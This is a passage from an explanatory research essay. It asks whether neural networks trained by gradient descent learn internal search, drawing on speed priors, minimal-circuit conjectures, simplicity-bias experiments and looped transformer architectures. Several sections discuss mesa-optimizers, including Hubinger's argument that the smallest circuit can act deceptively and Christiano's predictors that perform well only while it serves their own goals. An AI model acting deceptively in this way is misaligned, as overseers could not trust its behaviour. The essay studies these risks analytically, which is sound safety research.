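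People seem to combine both methods. Millidge cites cognitive science research suggesting that they rely on stored responses when a task is familiar or their attention is divided, and plan when a task is new and they can concentrate. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo also combine the two, but in a fixed way. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a similar hybrid that relies mostly on amortization. Millidge thinks powerful search within one forward pass would be difficult because the pass has a fixed length and current architectures lack recurrence and don't support branching, although larger networks or new designs could change that.

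### Searches with few candidates

Few of Vendrov's critics claimed that networks would learn brute-force search. One commenter on the essay asked why the choice had to be between pure search and none, and expected networks to learn many heuristics along with a much more efficient search that uses them. Vendrov agreed that networks might already do something like this. But Vendrov would not call an algorithm very search-like if it took five steps of gradient descent in a billion-dimensional space and then acted, because whatever supplied the starting point and the error signal would have done nearly all the optimization.

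Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar numerical argument in a comment on another essay by Wentworth, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. A model limited to $10^{15}$ operations cannot consider $10^{100}$ plans. It might consider ten, or even a million, but then most of the selection happens when it generates those plans. Picking one plan out of $10^{100}$ takes about 332 bits of selection. Choosing the best of a million plans supplies about 20 of those bits, or 6%, and choosing the best of ten supplies about 3. The heuristics that generate the plans have to supply the rest.

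This hybrid view makes the boundary between search and heuristics hard to draw. Demski observes that a good search algorithm contains a controller, because every evaluation takes processing time and the algorithm has to decide which option to evaluate next. The longer evaluations take, the more the algorithm relies on that controller. In the limit, it can't evaluate any options and has to produce one good answer directly, which is pure control.

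Wentworth instead objected that efficient general-purpose search gets little of its power from evaluating whole candidates. Trial and error scales very badly with the number of things to decide, Wentworth wrote in the discussion of *What's General-Purpose Search*, so most of the work is in breaking a large problem into small ones. For example, ten decisions with ten options each allow 10 billion complete plans, but if the decisions are independent, a planner can settle them one at a time with only 100 evaluations. Real decisions interact, so the saving is usually smaller.

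Wentworth also argued that networks could learn general methods for producing heuristics, such as solving an easier version of the problem first. Such a network would not need to store separate heuristics for every problem, and its search would still need far fewer evaluations than brute force. Vendrov called this a strong argument for expecting inner optimizers that resemble A*, reported a substantial change of view, and added Wentworth's reply to the essay's caveats.

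Vendrov conceded less on recursion, where a search solves a problem by running itself on smaller parts of it. Recursion favours search only in recurrent architectures, which can reuse the same weights. A standard transformer has different weights in each layer, so it would need another copy of the procedure in a later layer. Vendrov also still rejected the compression argument, arguing that training with weight decay favours small weights rather than short programs.

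The concession on heuristics leaves open how much A*-like search a network could run. Vendrov had said in the earlier discussion that A* typically evaluates millions of candidates on realistic problems. A search inside a single forward pass would probably have to evaluate far fewer, so it would need better heuristics. Producing those heuristics at run time would use some of the computation available for the search.

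### Disagreements about words and about predictions

Part of the disagreement between Wentworth and Vendrov is only about what to call search, since both could accept the same description of how a given planner works. A commenter on Vendrov's essay said that the absence of narrow search would not be very interesting for alignment. That is right if general-purpose planning causes the dangerous failures, because a network could plan competently for the wrong goal after considering very few candidates.

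Other disagreements are about facts. The same commenter said that AlphaZero's policy network, running without tree search, definitely performs search. Vendrov expected that it doesn't, but thought it might fail in similar ways because it learned to imitate the results of a search. They attributed their disagreement to definitions, but what the network computes is an empirical question, and experiments on chess and Sokoban networks provide evidence about it.

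They also disagreed about how far a system can get without search. The commenter argued that a bundle of heuristics could build a steam engine only through a long process of evolutionary trial and error. Vendrov attributed human success more to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge across generations. Vendrov pointed to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, as an example of strong play without weighing many possibilities. AlphaStar supports the claim that search is unnecessary in one complex game, but inventing a new machine may require more than playing a game with fixed rules does.

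Vendrov speculated that, at a given level of capability, search is more brittle than control and more likely to generalize catastrophically. If so, an agent trained end to end might be safer than a tool that writes programs for people, because the tool, like human programmers, would tend to write programs that explicitly search for ways to optimize simple objectives. Vendrov was unsure of this and thought both search and control could be lethal at very high levels of capability.

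Two experiments could distinguish between the predictions without settling the definition of search. The first gives a network a new goal in a familiar environment. A general-purpose planner should be able to pursue the goal at once, whereas a network with heuristics tuned to the old goal should need more training. The second runs a network with repeatable layers for more steps. If the network compares candidates, the extra steps should help most on hard problems, where its first guess is often wrong. If it applies stored rules, they should help little once the rules have run, although a long chain of rules could also benefit from more steps.

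## How a joint price on length and running time treats search

The compression argument is about the length of a program in bits, and Vendrov's argument is about how much computation it uses. Weighing them against each other requires an exchange rate, the number of extra bits worth accepting to halve the running time. Nobody knows the rate in real training, or whether there is a single one. But we can work out what a given rate implies by imagining an idealized selector that picks, from all the programs that solve a task, the one with the lowest combined penalty for length and running time.

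### The speed prior

A prior assigns each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. In the theory of prediction Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, a program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$, regardless of its running time. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objects that this gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, assumes instead that the machine that generates the data has limited resources, so the total probability of all data that no method can compute within time $t$ should be at most inversely proportional to $t$.

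The usual joint price on length and time comes from a measure by Leonid Levin. A program $p$ that has $\ell(p)$ bits and runs for $t(p)$ steps costs

$$\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p)$$

so doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. A 1,000-bit program that runs for about a million steps costs 1,020 bits.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, built a prior from this cost by giving each program the weight $2^{-\ell}/t$. They also showed that the weights in Schmidhuber's original prior are $2^{-2\ell}/t$, up to a constant factor, so saving one bit offsets a fourfold increase in running time instead of a doubling. This difference determines whether brute-force search is worthwhile. Below, "speed prior" means the version with Levin's cost, which is how AI safety researchers generally use the term.

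Despite its name, the speed prior penalizes running time very lightly. Sorting ten numbers by random shuffling takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. At 20 steps per shuffle, that is roughly $2^{26}$ steps, which adds 26 bits to the penalty. An ordinary sorting routine that takes 100 steps adds about 7. The prior would therefore still favor random shuffling if its program were 20 bits shorter, which is less than three characters of code. The stored table of answers scores far worse than either because it is around 80 million bits long.

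The small penalty on running time does little harm to prediction. Filan and colleagues proved that if a program can compute a sequence in polynomial time, a predictor based on their prior makes a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

### Fewest gates and least depth

Two other selectors choose among boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of logic gates. One picks the circuit with the fewest gates, and the other picks the one with the least serial depth. A program can check a million candidates by running the same few lines a million times, but a circuit needs a separate copy of the checking gates for each candidate. The table shows roughly how each cost grows.

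| Measure of cost | Effect of doubling the candidates a search checks | Effect of doubling the entries in a stored table |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | Almost none | Doubles the length |
| Length plus $\log_2$ of running time | Adds 1 bit | Doubles the length |
| Number of gates | Doubles the gates that do the checking | Up to double the gates |
| Depth | Adds one round of comparison | Adds one step to the lookup |

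Counting gates penalizes a large search far more than the speed prior does, because the number of gates grows with the amount of computation, while the speed prior's penalty grows only with its logarithm. Depth barely limits either a wide search or a huge table, since the gates for both can run in parallel.

### Searching for a program instead of storing it

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has used the speed prior to work out when a selector would choose a search. Suppose the selector must find a program $M$ whose behaviour has some property $P$ that is quick to check. For example, $M$ might be a rule that divides a huge network in two so that few links cross the divide, which one can test by sampling links. Christiano assumes that a fairly simple and fast $M$ exists but is much longer than a statement of $P$.

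Suppose the selector picks the shortest program that has property $P$ and runs within some time limit. If the limit is generous, it will pick a program that searches for a simple program with property $P$ and a tighter time limit, then runs the one it finds, instead of picking $M$. The searching program has to contain $P$ and a search procedure, but not $M$.

Putting a price on time can prevent this. Let $\lambda$ be the price in bits of doubling the running time, $L$ the length of $M$, $t$ its running time, and $c$ the number of bits needed to write down $P$ and the search procedure. Brute force has to try about $2^L$ programs to find one of $L$ bits. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a standard way to do this, called Levin search, which runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of $\ell$ bits a fraction $2^{-\ell}$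 of the time. It finds $M$ in at most $2^L$ times the time needed to run $M$ and check the result. If checking is quick, the two costs are

$$\text{stored program: } L + \lambda \log_2 t \qquad\qquad \text{search: } c + \lambda\,(L + \log_2 t)$$

Brute-force search has the lower total penalty when $(1 - \lambda)L > c$. Under the speed prior, $\lambda = 1$ and the left side is zero, so this never happens. Each extra bit of $M$ either takes one bit to store or doubles the search time, and both add the same penalty. For any smaller $\lambda$, search has the lower penalty once $M$ is long enough. Christiano therefore regards the speed prior as the lowest reasonable penalty on time in this setting.

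In Christiano's example, the penalty is half a bit per doubling of running time. $M$ has 1,000 bits and runs for $2^{2000}$ steps, which is impossible in practice but makes the exponents easy to follow. Storing $M$ has a total penalty of 1,000 + 2,000/2 = 2,000 bits. The search takes $2^{1000} \times 2^{2000} = 2^{3000}$ steps, so its penalty is 3,000/2 = 1,500 bits. Christiano's sums are right but leave out $c$, on the assumption that $P$ is very simple. The search has the lower penalty as long as $c$ is below 500 bits.

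Filan and colleagues derived the same rate, half a bit per doubling, for Schmidhuber's original prior. Christiano's result for the speed prior therefore does not hold for the original version, under which brute-force search for a long enough program is worthwhile.

The next table repeats the calculation at other prices. Its last column is for a search that finds $M$ after $2^{500}$ trials instead of $2^{1000}$.

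| Price of doubling the time | Stored program | Brute-force search | Better search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits (length only) | 1,000 | $c$ | $c$ |
| ½ bit | 2,000 | 1,500 + $c$ | 1,250 + $c$ |
| 1 bit (speed prior) | 3,000 | 3,000 + $c$ | 2,500 + $c$ |
| 2 bits | 5,000 | 6,000 + $c$ | 5,000 + $c$ |

Christiano's example of a better search is a local search, which improves a program through small changes and fills in all 1,000 bits in $2^{500}$ steps. It wins under the speed prior if $c$ is below 500 bits, but no longer wins once the penalty reaches two bits per doubling of running time. Such a search also penalizes running time more heavily than the selector that chose it. If finding a program of $L$ bits takes $2^{L/2}$ trials, the search first reaches the program with the lowest $L/2 + \log_2 t$, where $t$ is the program's running time. This is equivalent to minimizing $L + 2\log_2 t$,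 a penalty of two bits per doubling.

The price needed to rule out search therefore depends on the best search algorithm available. If some method needed only $L^3$ trials, it would find a 1,000-bit program in a billion trials, or about $2^{30}$. If we leave out $c$, storing the program would have the lower total only if the price were above 33 bits per doubling of running time.

Hutter proved that for any formally specified problem, one program is both nearly the shortest and, on large inputs, nearly the fastest. Its length is within a constant of the shortest program provably equivalent to the specification. Its running time is about five times that of any equivalent program with a provable and easily computed time bound, plus a fixed delay. This program is itself a search through mathematical proofs for ones showing that a faster program is correct. The delay is enormous, growing roughly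 as 2 to the power of the proof's length, but it is added to the running time, whereas the overhead in Levin search multiplies it. When the fast program takes long enough to run, the delay hardly matters, and the search can be favored even under the speed prior.

### Storing facts or working them out again

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* expects the opposite of Christiano's conclusion. It tentatively argues that, under most reasonable weightings of length against running time, storing a useful fact incurs a smaller joint penalty than rederiving it by search each time, because a search also has to consider several wrong candidates. It also questions why an inner search would find a much better strategy than the outer selector could have found with a little more effort.

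For brute force, the calculation above agrees with the essay if each doubling of running time counts as one bit or more. It disagrees for the better searches, where the essay describes its own reasoning as a vague intuition. Facts that change from one input to the next raise another difficulty. A selector counts a program's length once, however many inputs the program handles, but it counts the running time of a single run. Suppose 1,000 inputs each need a different 20-bit answer, and the answers have no pattern except that a short test recognizes the right one. Storing them all takes 20,000 bits. At one bit per doubling, trying all $2^{20}$ possible answers for each input, with $2^{10}$ steps per test, adds only 30 bits for running time to the program's length.

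In Christiano's argument, the search would return the same $M$ on every run, so the selector could store $M$ instead of searching for it each time. A maze-solver, however, searches for a different path in each maze. The speed prior gives no general reason to avoid that kind of search, and it strongly favours searching over storing a large table.

### Whether the smallest circuit can be a search

Counting gates penalizes computation much more heavily. Christiano worried about predictors with goals of their own, which predict well only while that serves those goals, so in *Open question* he asked whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem could be such a predictor. He suspected that it could not. If part of the circuit computes whether to predict well and the answer is always yes, a smaller circuit could leave that part out and simply predict.

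Hubinger and colleagues extended this idea to search with a "speculative conjecture" that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. Sorting ten numbers fits the claim about the smallest circuit, because a fixed arrangement of 29 units can sort any ten numbers without trying out whole orderings. Each unit compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order.

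But the reasoning behind Christiano's question does not apply to every search. A circuit can drop a calculation that always gives the same answer. If the answer depends on the input, the circuit needs another way to produce it, which could take more gates than the search did. The part of the conjecture about depth has a further weakness, because minimizing only depth creates no pressure to remove gates outside the longest chain. A wide search that fits within the minimum depth could therefore remain.

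Either kind of claim is hard to prove. The natural approach would be to take a circuit that searches and show how to build a smaller one that does the same job. But in *Open question*, Christiano pointed out that the relevant parts of a circuit could be so tangled, even deliberately encrypted, that no efficient procedure could separate them. A proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to construct it.

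### When the fastest solution is to learn

Later in 2019, Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit might search after all. For example, if a circuit must classify images using labelled examples that change every time, no single stored classifier is enough. The smallest circuit might then run a learning algorithm on the examples, as people do, and learning is a search over possible classifiers.

Hubinger's formal argument was about deception. It assumes a set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$ for which the smallest circuit that reaches some average score $B$ works by searching for a policy and then running it. It also assumes that on at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive. Hubinger then combines the set into a single task $T^*$, which begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random. If $V_T(\pi)$ is the expected score of circuit $\pi$ on task $T$, then

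$$V_{T^*}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}} V_T(\pi)$$

A circuit therefore reaches $B$ on the combined task exactly when it reaches $B$ on the set, so the smallest such circuit is the same for both. This means the smallest circuit for a single task can behave deceptively on some inputs.

The step from many tasks to one is proved, but it doesn't show whether the smallest circuit searches. One commenter noticed that the proof never uses the assumption about search and works for any property in place of deception. Applied to search, it shows only that if the smallest circuit for some set of tasks searches, so does the smallest circuit for some single task. The argument assumes that such a set exists, whereas Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that none does.

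Rohin Shah questioned this assumption in the comments. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write a good image classifier directly, but a selector that considers every circuit doesn't have that problem. Shah argued that if the fastest solution leaves out unnecessary reasoning about deception, it would also leave out unnecessary search, and could contain the search's output instead. With several tasks, it could identify the task and then run the stored policy for it. Without a preference for simplicity, the alternatives to search include a giant lookup table, which can be very fast.

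Hubinger replied that the smallest circuit is different from the fastest program, because every entry in a lookup table takes up gates. Hubinger therefore expects the table to be smaller than a learning algorithm when there are few different learning problems, and larger when there are enough of them. If a learning algorithm needs a billion gates and each stored policy needs 100,000, storing policies takes fewer gates for up to 10,000 tasks, and learning takes fewer beyond that. If the stored policies can share most of their parts, so that each new one adds only 1,000 gates, the crossover moves to about a million tasks.

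Hubinger's other reply was that a table can be slow too, because finding the right entry in a huge one takes time. Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function. Such a function is bowl-shaped, so following the slope downhill leads to the minimum. Hubinger would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent across all such functions, and thought the same was probably true of a large enough finite set of them.

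Shah accepted the distinction between small circuits and fast programs, and agreed that a table would not be the fastest solution for an unlimited set of inputs. But Shah still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics, with no general learning algorithm. Hubinger's case is strong against tables but much weaker against this alternative. Showing that a search is the smallest circuit for some task requires ruling out every smaller circuit, including those made of heuristics, and Hubinger does not attempt this.

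The convex example is also limited evidence for search in the narrow sense. A circuit that ran a few steps of gradient descent would be an optimizer by Hubinger's definition, but Vendrov would not call it very search-like.

### What gradient descent does instead

Gradient descent does not minimize any of these measures. An ordinary network performs the same number of operations whatever its weights are, so selecting only on its nominal size and depth could not favor one setting of the weights over another.

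*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* makes a similar point about networks that run several times before they act. A standard gradient cannot adjust the number of runs, so an outer procedure has to choose it. Developers have a reason to keep the number low, because with a fixed budget, more runs per action leave fewer training episodes. The essay suggests starting with few runs and adding more only until performance is good enough. This would restrain running time through a limit that someone raises in steps, without setting a fixed rate between bits and time.

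The closest idealized selector picks the shortest program within a time limit, though the limit in a network is far below the running times in Christiano's example. Suppose a forward pass has $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) operations and testing one candidate program takes $2^{20}$. Brute force could then test at most $2^{20}$ programs, enough to find a program of about 20 bits. Even if the search procedure took up no space, it would save at most 20 bits of storage. Delegation of the kind Christiano describes would therefore gain almost nothing in one pass unless the network had a much better search method than brute force.

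Gradient descent doesn't minimize program length within that limit either. Any preference it has for short programs comes indirectly, through its simplicity bias. In *Open question*, Christiano thought the puzzle about smallest circuits mattered little in itself, because almost all realistic learning procedures have a strong simplicity prior, for example through weight sharing.

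## Whether a network's simplicity is the kind that search has

Christiano's remark that learning procedures have a strong simplicity prior supports the compression argument only if the prior favours short programs. Carlsmith finds that debates about what training selects for are often vague about what "simple" means, and notes that Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down an algorithm. Experiments on neural networks have mostly measured how patterned or smooth a network's outputs are. A search procedure can have short code and still produce outputs that are neither patterned nor smooth.

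### Experiments on simplicity bias

The early evidence came from untrained networks. In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis drew the weights of small networks at random many times and counted how often each function appeared. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, and the choice of random distribution for the weights made little difference. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues also found strong biases in simple networks with random weights. Neither experiment used gradient descent, so these biases must come from the architecture.

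Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether this bias explains what trained networks learn. Their main test system takes seven binary inputs and gives one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so one can write any function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are about $3 \times 10^{38}$ such strings. The complexity measure, $K$, comes from Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding chunks that have already occurred. A string of alternating zeros and ones gets a low score, and a string of coin tosses gets a high one. According to the 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the probability that random weights produce a function $f$ has an approximate upper limit,

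$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants.

The bias has to be this steep because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$, and a probability that shrinks like $2^{-K}$ cancels that growth. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance on the test half. The networks did well when the target function was simple. A wider spread of initial weights weakened the bias, and networks with the weakest bias did significantly worse on simple targets, even though they still gave the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the average probability. All the networks did badly on very complex targets.

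These results also support the volume argument. Random sampling of weights predicted fairly well which functions gradient descent would find, so training in these small networks behaved roughly like a random draw from the weight settings that fit the data.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, measured smoothness instead. They moved in a straight line from one training example to another and added up every rise and fall in the network's output along the way. The average of this sum over many lines is the total variation,

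$$\mathrm{TV}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x_1, x_2} \int_{x_1}^{x_2} |f'(x)| \, dx$$

They then changed the bias by replacing the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For each dataset, an outer training loop optimized a new activation function for the network's performance on unseen examples.

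The new activation functions barely improved on ReLU at classifying images. They helped much more when the network had to output a digit's value as a number instead of a category, and on that task the more accurate networks had higher total variation. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new functions closed the gap. In tabular data, a small change in an input, such as the day of the week, can abruptly change the right answer, and a bias towards smooth functions makes such changes hard to learn.

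The simplicity bias also failed in cases of shortcut learning, where a network relies on an easy cue that happens to correlate with the right answer in training. Such a shortcut is a heuristic, and often a simple one, like the wall-follower's rule in a maze.

### Smooth outputs and short code

Hubinger connected simplicity bias to search in *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), a post about double descent. In double descent, performance on new data improves as networks get larger, worsens around the size at which they can only just fit the training data, and then improves again. Beyond that size the training error is zero, so Hubinger attributed the second improvement to inductive bias. If that bias favours simplicity, larger networks find simpler solutions, which would strengthen the argument that training favours mesa-optimizers because they are compressed policies.

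Commenters on Hubinger's post questioned how much could be concluded from double descent. One pointed out that it disappears if developers stop training once performance on held-out data stops improving. Rohin Shah expected powerful systems to be too small relative to their data for the second improvement to matter, and thought the case for mesa-optimization should not depend on it. John Maxwell objected that people use "simple" to mean both smooth and short to describe, which need not go together. His example was a tall square wave, which has a short description but is not smooth. One line of code can produce either a wave that jumps between 0 and 1 a thousand times or a ramp from 0 to 1, but the wave has a total variation of 1,000 and the ramp has a total variation of 1.

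Maxwell also noted that weight decay makes a network smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights shortens the description without making the network smoother. Even if searching programs and the functions that gradient descent finds are all compressible, the two groups may not overlap. Maxwell compared them to cats and dogs, which are both mammals, though seeing a cat is no reason to expect a dog.

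Lempel–Ziv complexity is closer to description length than total variation is, but it doesn't favor short programs that run for a long time either. Suppose a program of a few lines scrambles seven input bits a million times and then outputs the last bit. Its 128 outputs would probably look like coin tosses, so the function would get a high complexity score even though the program is short. If a slow program's outputs do form a regular pattern, the score is low, but a fast program with the same outputs gets the same score, because Lempel–Ziv complexity, like total variation, depends only on the function and not on how it is computed.

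The Boolean system is also too small to test the compression argument directly. A table for any of its functions takes only 128 bits, so a search procedure as large as the 5,000-bit path-finder in the maze example could not be a shorter description.

Algorithmic tasks provide more direct evidence that a short program is not enough to make a function easy for a network to learn. In grokking, a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. A typical example is modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock. The correct rule takes one line of code, but its outputs repeat and jump instead of changing smoothly. Teney and colleagues found that new activation functions could eliminate the delay, which supports their explanation that the bias of standard networks does not suit the task. That bias can therefore work against a function with a very short program,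 but it does not rule the function out, since a network that groks eventually generalizes.

### The unrolling objection

Search might also be at a disadvantage because a plain network can't store it compactly. A search repeats a cycle of proposing, evaluating and comparing, which a programmer can write once and put in a loop. In a plain network, a forward pass uses each weight only once, so every repetition needs its own weights. The unfinished essay *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* makes this objection to *Risks from Learned Optimization*. It grants, for the sake of argument, that training favours compressible algorithms, but argues that optimization algorithms are not compressible inside such a network. Genes are different, because the structures they help build, such as neurons, act repeatedly during a lifetime.

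Suppose that one step of a search takes 1 million bits of weights, and that a task needs 32 steps, each using the result of the one before. A set of heuristics that performs equally well takes 20 million bits. With a loop, the network can reuse the same weights for every step, so the search takes about 1 million bits. Without a loop, it needs a separate copy for each step, so the search takes 32 million. If each bit that a solution fixes halves its volume in weight space, the search with a loop has about $2^{19{,}000{,}000}$ times the volume of the heuristics, which have $2^{12{,}000{,}000}$ times the volume of the search without a loop.

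An ordinary network doesn't tie the 32 identical copies together, so training has to set the weights of each one separately. The volume argument therefore counts all 32 million bits, even though the copies have a short description, which is one copy and the instruction to repeat it. This is compatible with the experiments on random weights, because their formula gives only an upper limit on a function's probability. Complex functions must be rare, but a function with a short program can also be rare if the network needs many precisely set weights to compute it.

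The essay adds that gradient descent would be unlikely to coordinate the copies. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the loss would change if the others stayed the same, so 32 matching steps would have to develop in 32 places with nothing to keep them alike. This is a serious obstacle if the search is useless until every step works, but a much smaller one if each step improves the answer a little, because the first step can then lower the loss before the second exists. The copies also don't have to match exactly, and an early step may work better if it differs from a late one.

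The essayist stopped writing after finding a study in which simplified one-layer transformers learned a variant of gradient descent, which seemed to refute the argument. On reflection, the essayist decided that it did not, because the transformers had trained on very particular kinds of problems. That is reasonable for general-purpose search, but the study does count against any claim that networks cannot learn a step of optimization at all.

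The objection is strongest against long searches. On the figures above, unrolled search takes fewer bits than the heuristics if it needs fewer than 20 steps. Limited compute also favours small searches, so training could still select a search with few steps under both simplicity pressure and limited compute.

The total also depends on how much of each step has to be repeated. Suppose that 900,000 of the 1 million bits prepare information that every step can use, such as a map of a maze's walls. The network needs to store those bits only once, so 32 steps take 0.9 + 32 × 0.1 = 4.1 million bits, far fewer than the heuristics take. Maze-solving fits this description well, since extending a path by one cell takes little knowledge once the walls are known. Chess fits it badly because every move creates a new position, and judging that position takes most of the chess knowledge stored in the network.

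### Which networks can reuse a step

The penalty for unrolling depends on where an architecture shares weights. A plain feed-forward network shares none, so it needs separate copies even for candidates it evaluates side by side. A standard transformer applies the same weights to every token position in parallel, but within one forward pass it cannot feed a step's result back into the weights that produced it. It can do something similar across passes by taking its own output text as input.

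A recurrent network can repeat a computation because it uses the same weights at each time step and carries its state from one step to the next. Hubinger and colleagues had expected search to be easier to reach in such networks, and a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban has become a standard place to look for it. A looped transformer can do something similar while processing a single token, by running the token's internal representation through the same layers several times before producing an output. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, traces the idea to a 2018 design called the Universal Transformer. A recent example he gives, Nanbeige4.2-3B, runs its 22 layers twice, so it applies 44 layers but stores weights for only 22.

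A network with a limited number of loops still has to store several copies of the search step. The table applies the earlier figures to each architecture, on the assumption that the steps divide evenly among the loops.

| Architecture | Where it reuses weights | Bits for 32 dependent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain feed-forward network | Nowhere | 32 million |
| Standard transformer | Across token positions, in parallel | 32 million |
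| Transformer with 2 loops | Across 2 passes through its layers | 16 million |
| Transformer with 4 loops | Across 4 passes | 8 million |
| Transformer with 32 loops | Across 32 passes | About 1 million |
| Recurrent network | At every time step | About 1 million |

Two loops are enough to bring the search's description length below the heuristics' 20 million bits. But looping removes only the penalty on description length. The network must still carry out all 32 steps, so Vendrov's objection about computation still applies.

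One of the looped models in *Closing the Loop* (2026) passes through its layers three times, for a total of 72 layer applications. A standard model with 72 separate layers uses the same computation per token and differs from the looped model only in its weights. A standard model with as many weights as the looped one generates text about three times faster.

### Looped language models

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters. A few layers encode the input, a central block runs repeatedly, and a few more layers produce the output. The number of repetitions varied at random during training. At 32 repetitions, the model has an effective depth of 132 layers. The central block receives the original input again at every repetition, because many iterative procedures need it at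 each step. The paper's example is gradient descent, which cannot minimise a function that depends on the data if it has the data only at the start.

Geiping and colleagues hoped that making a model heavy on computation and light on parameters would create a strong prior towards "thinking" instead of memorizing, which applies the compression argument to model design. As the number of loops increased, their model, Huginn, answered 49.1%, 65.1%, 69.5% and then 69.9% of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a test of school-level science. OLMo-7B, a standard model with twice as many parameters and about three times as much training data, scored 68.8%, and the newer OLMo 2 scored 82.8%.

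If the loops carried out a search, the later ones should help most on hard questions. The results show little sign of this, since the last increase in loops added 0.4 points on ARC-Easy and 0.5 points on the harder ARC-Challenge. But both tests depend heavily on knowledge, so they are poor tests for search.

Other researchers have used fewer loops. According to the 2026 essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Saunshi and colleagues (2025) looped four-layer networks up to 12 times and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the effective depth. On that pattern, each doubling of the number of loops adds about the same amount of accuracy, so each extra loop adds less than the one before. ByteDance's Ouro models, which have 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, use four loops. The larger one has 48 layers, for a total of 192 layer applications.

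Ouro's makers reported that it used its parameters more efficiently than larger standard models. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, object that this comparison ignores training computation. Running a model four times takes about four times the training computation, so the 2.6-billion-parameter model should be compared with one of about 10.4 billion parameters. By the same calculation, Huginn with 32 loops should be compared with a model of 112 billion parameters.

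Gao and colleagues' own model, Loopie, has two loops and 20 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 2 billion. They compared it with a standard model that has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and matched the two on measured training time rather than number of operations. Loopie did worse at first, moved ahead after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion. Smaller versions also did better than their comparison models at four sizes. By a rough count, Loopie does about 42% more layer computation per token, but it makes up the time because storing fewer layers lets the hardware process larger batches. Part of its advantage therefore comes from efficient use of hardware, which is not evidence that looping helps a network learn better algorithms.

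*Truncate or Not?* (2026) compared looped and standard models at equal training computation. Models with two loops had 27–32% fewer parameters outside the embedding layers, and their prediction loss was within 0.008 nats of the standard models'. With 8% more computation, one looped model's loss was 0.007 nats lower than that of the standard model it was compared with. Looping twice therefore saves a substantial number of parameters but barely changes performance.

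The low loop counts are a deliberate choice. Gao and colleagues varied the number of loops and found that the benefit of each extra loop fell quickly, with the increase from one to two being the most worthwhile. Beyond two loops, they judged that the training budget was better used on more layers, wider layers or more data. They acknowledge that more loops may be worthwhile where computation at run time is cheap. For large models in 2026, though, training costs favour far fewer repetitions than the 32 in the worked example.

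Loopie also repeats its layers in an order that would suit search poorly. Huginn and Ouro run through a series of layers and then start the series again, whereas Loopie runs layer 1 twice, then layer 2 twice, and so on. Gao and colleagues found that this order eventually gave better results in their models. But if one layer proposes candidates and a later one evaluates them, the results of the evaluation can't be fed back to the first layer. A search whose cycle spans several layers would therefore need a separate set of layers for each cycle in Loopie, as it would in a standard transformer.

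### Iteration without search

There is better evidence that looping favours iterative algorithms than that it favours search. In their review of earlier work, Gao and colleagues report that looped transformers can carry out several steps of gradient descent on examples in the prompt with far fewer parameters than standard transformers. They also report that recurrent models do particularly well on Sudoku, mazes and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, and that on reasoning tasks, shallow looped networks can approach the performance of deeper networks with separate layers.

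Sudoku and mazes are natural tasks for search, but some iterative methods solve them without comparing candidates. In a maze without loops, a network could repeatedly fill in every dead end until only the route from entrance to exit remained, without ever considering alternative routes. This procedure has short code and takes many dependent steps, so weight sharing helps it exactly as much as it helps search. A result on mazes is evidence for search only if researchers also find out whether the network searches or fills in dead ends.

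A network that has learned a stable iterative procedure should be able to solve harder problems by running longer than it did in training. The results are mixed. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that Huginn can use 64 loops, while Fu and colleagues (2026) found that performance became unpredictable beyond the number of loops used in training. Some looped networks may therefore have learned a computation tied to a particular number of steps, rather than a general procedure that they could keep running.

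### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

Looping may already be part of a leading commercial model. In early September 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping. In a Fortune article on safety experts' reactions, Kahn (2026) wrote that OpenAI had used the method for part of the model. Kahn also reported that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had responded that the company limited its use of looping.

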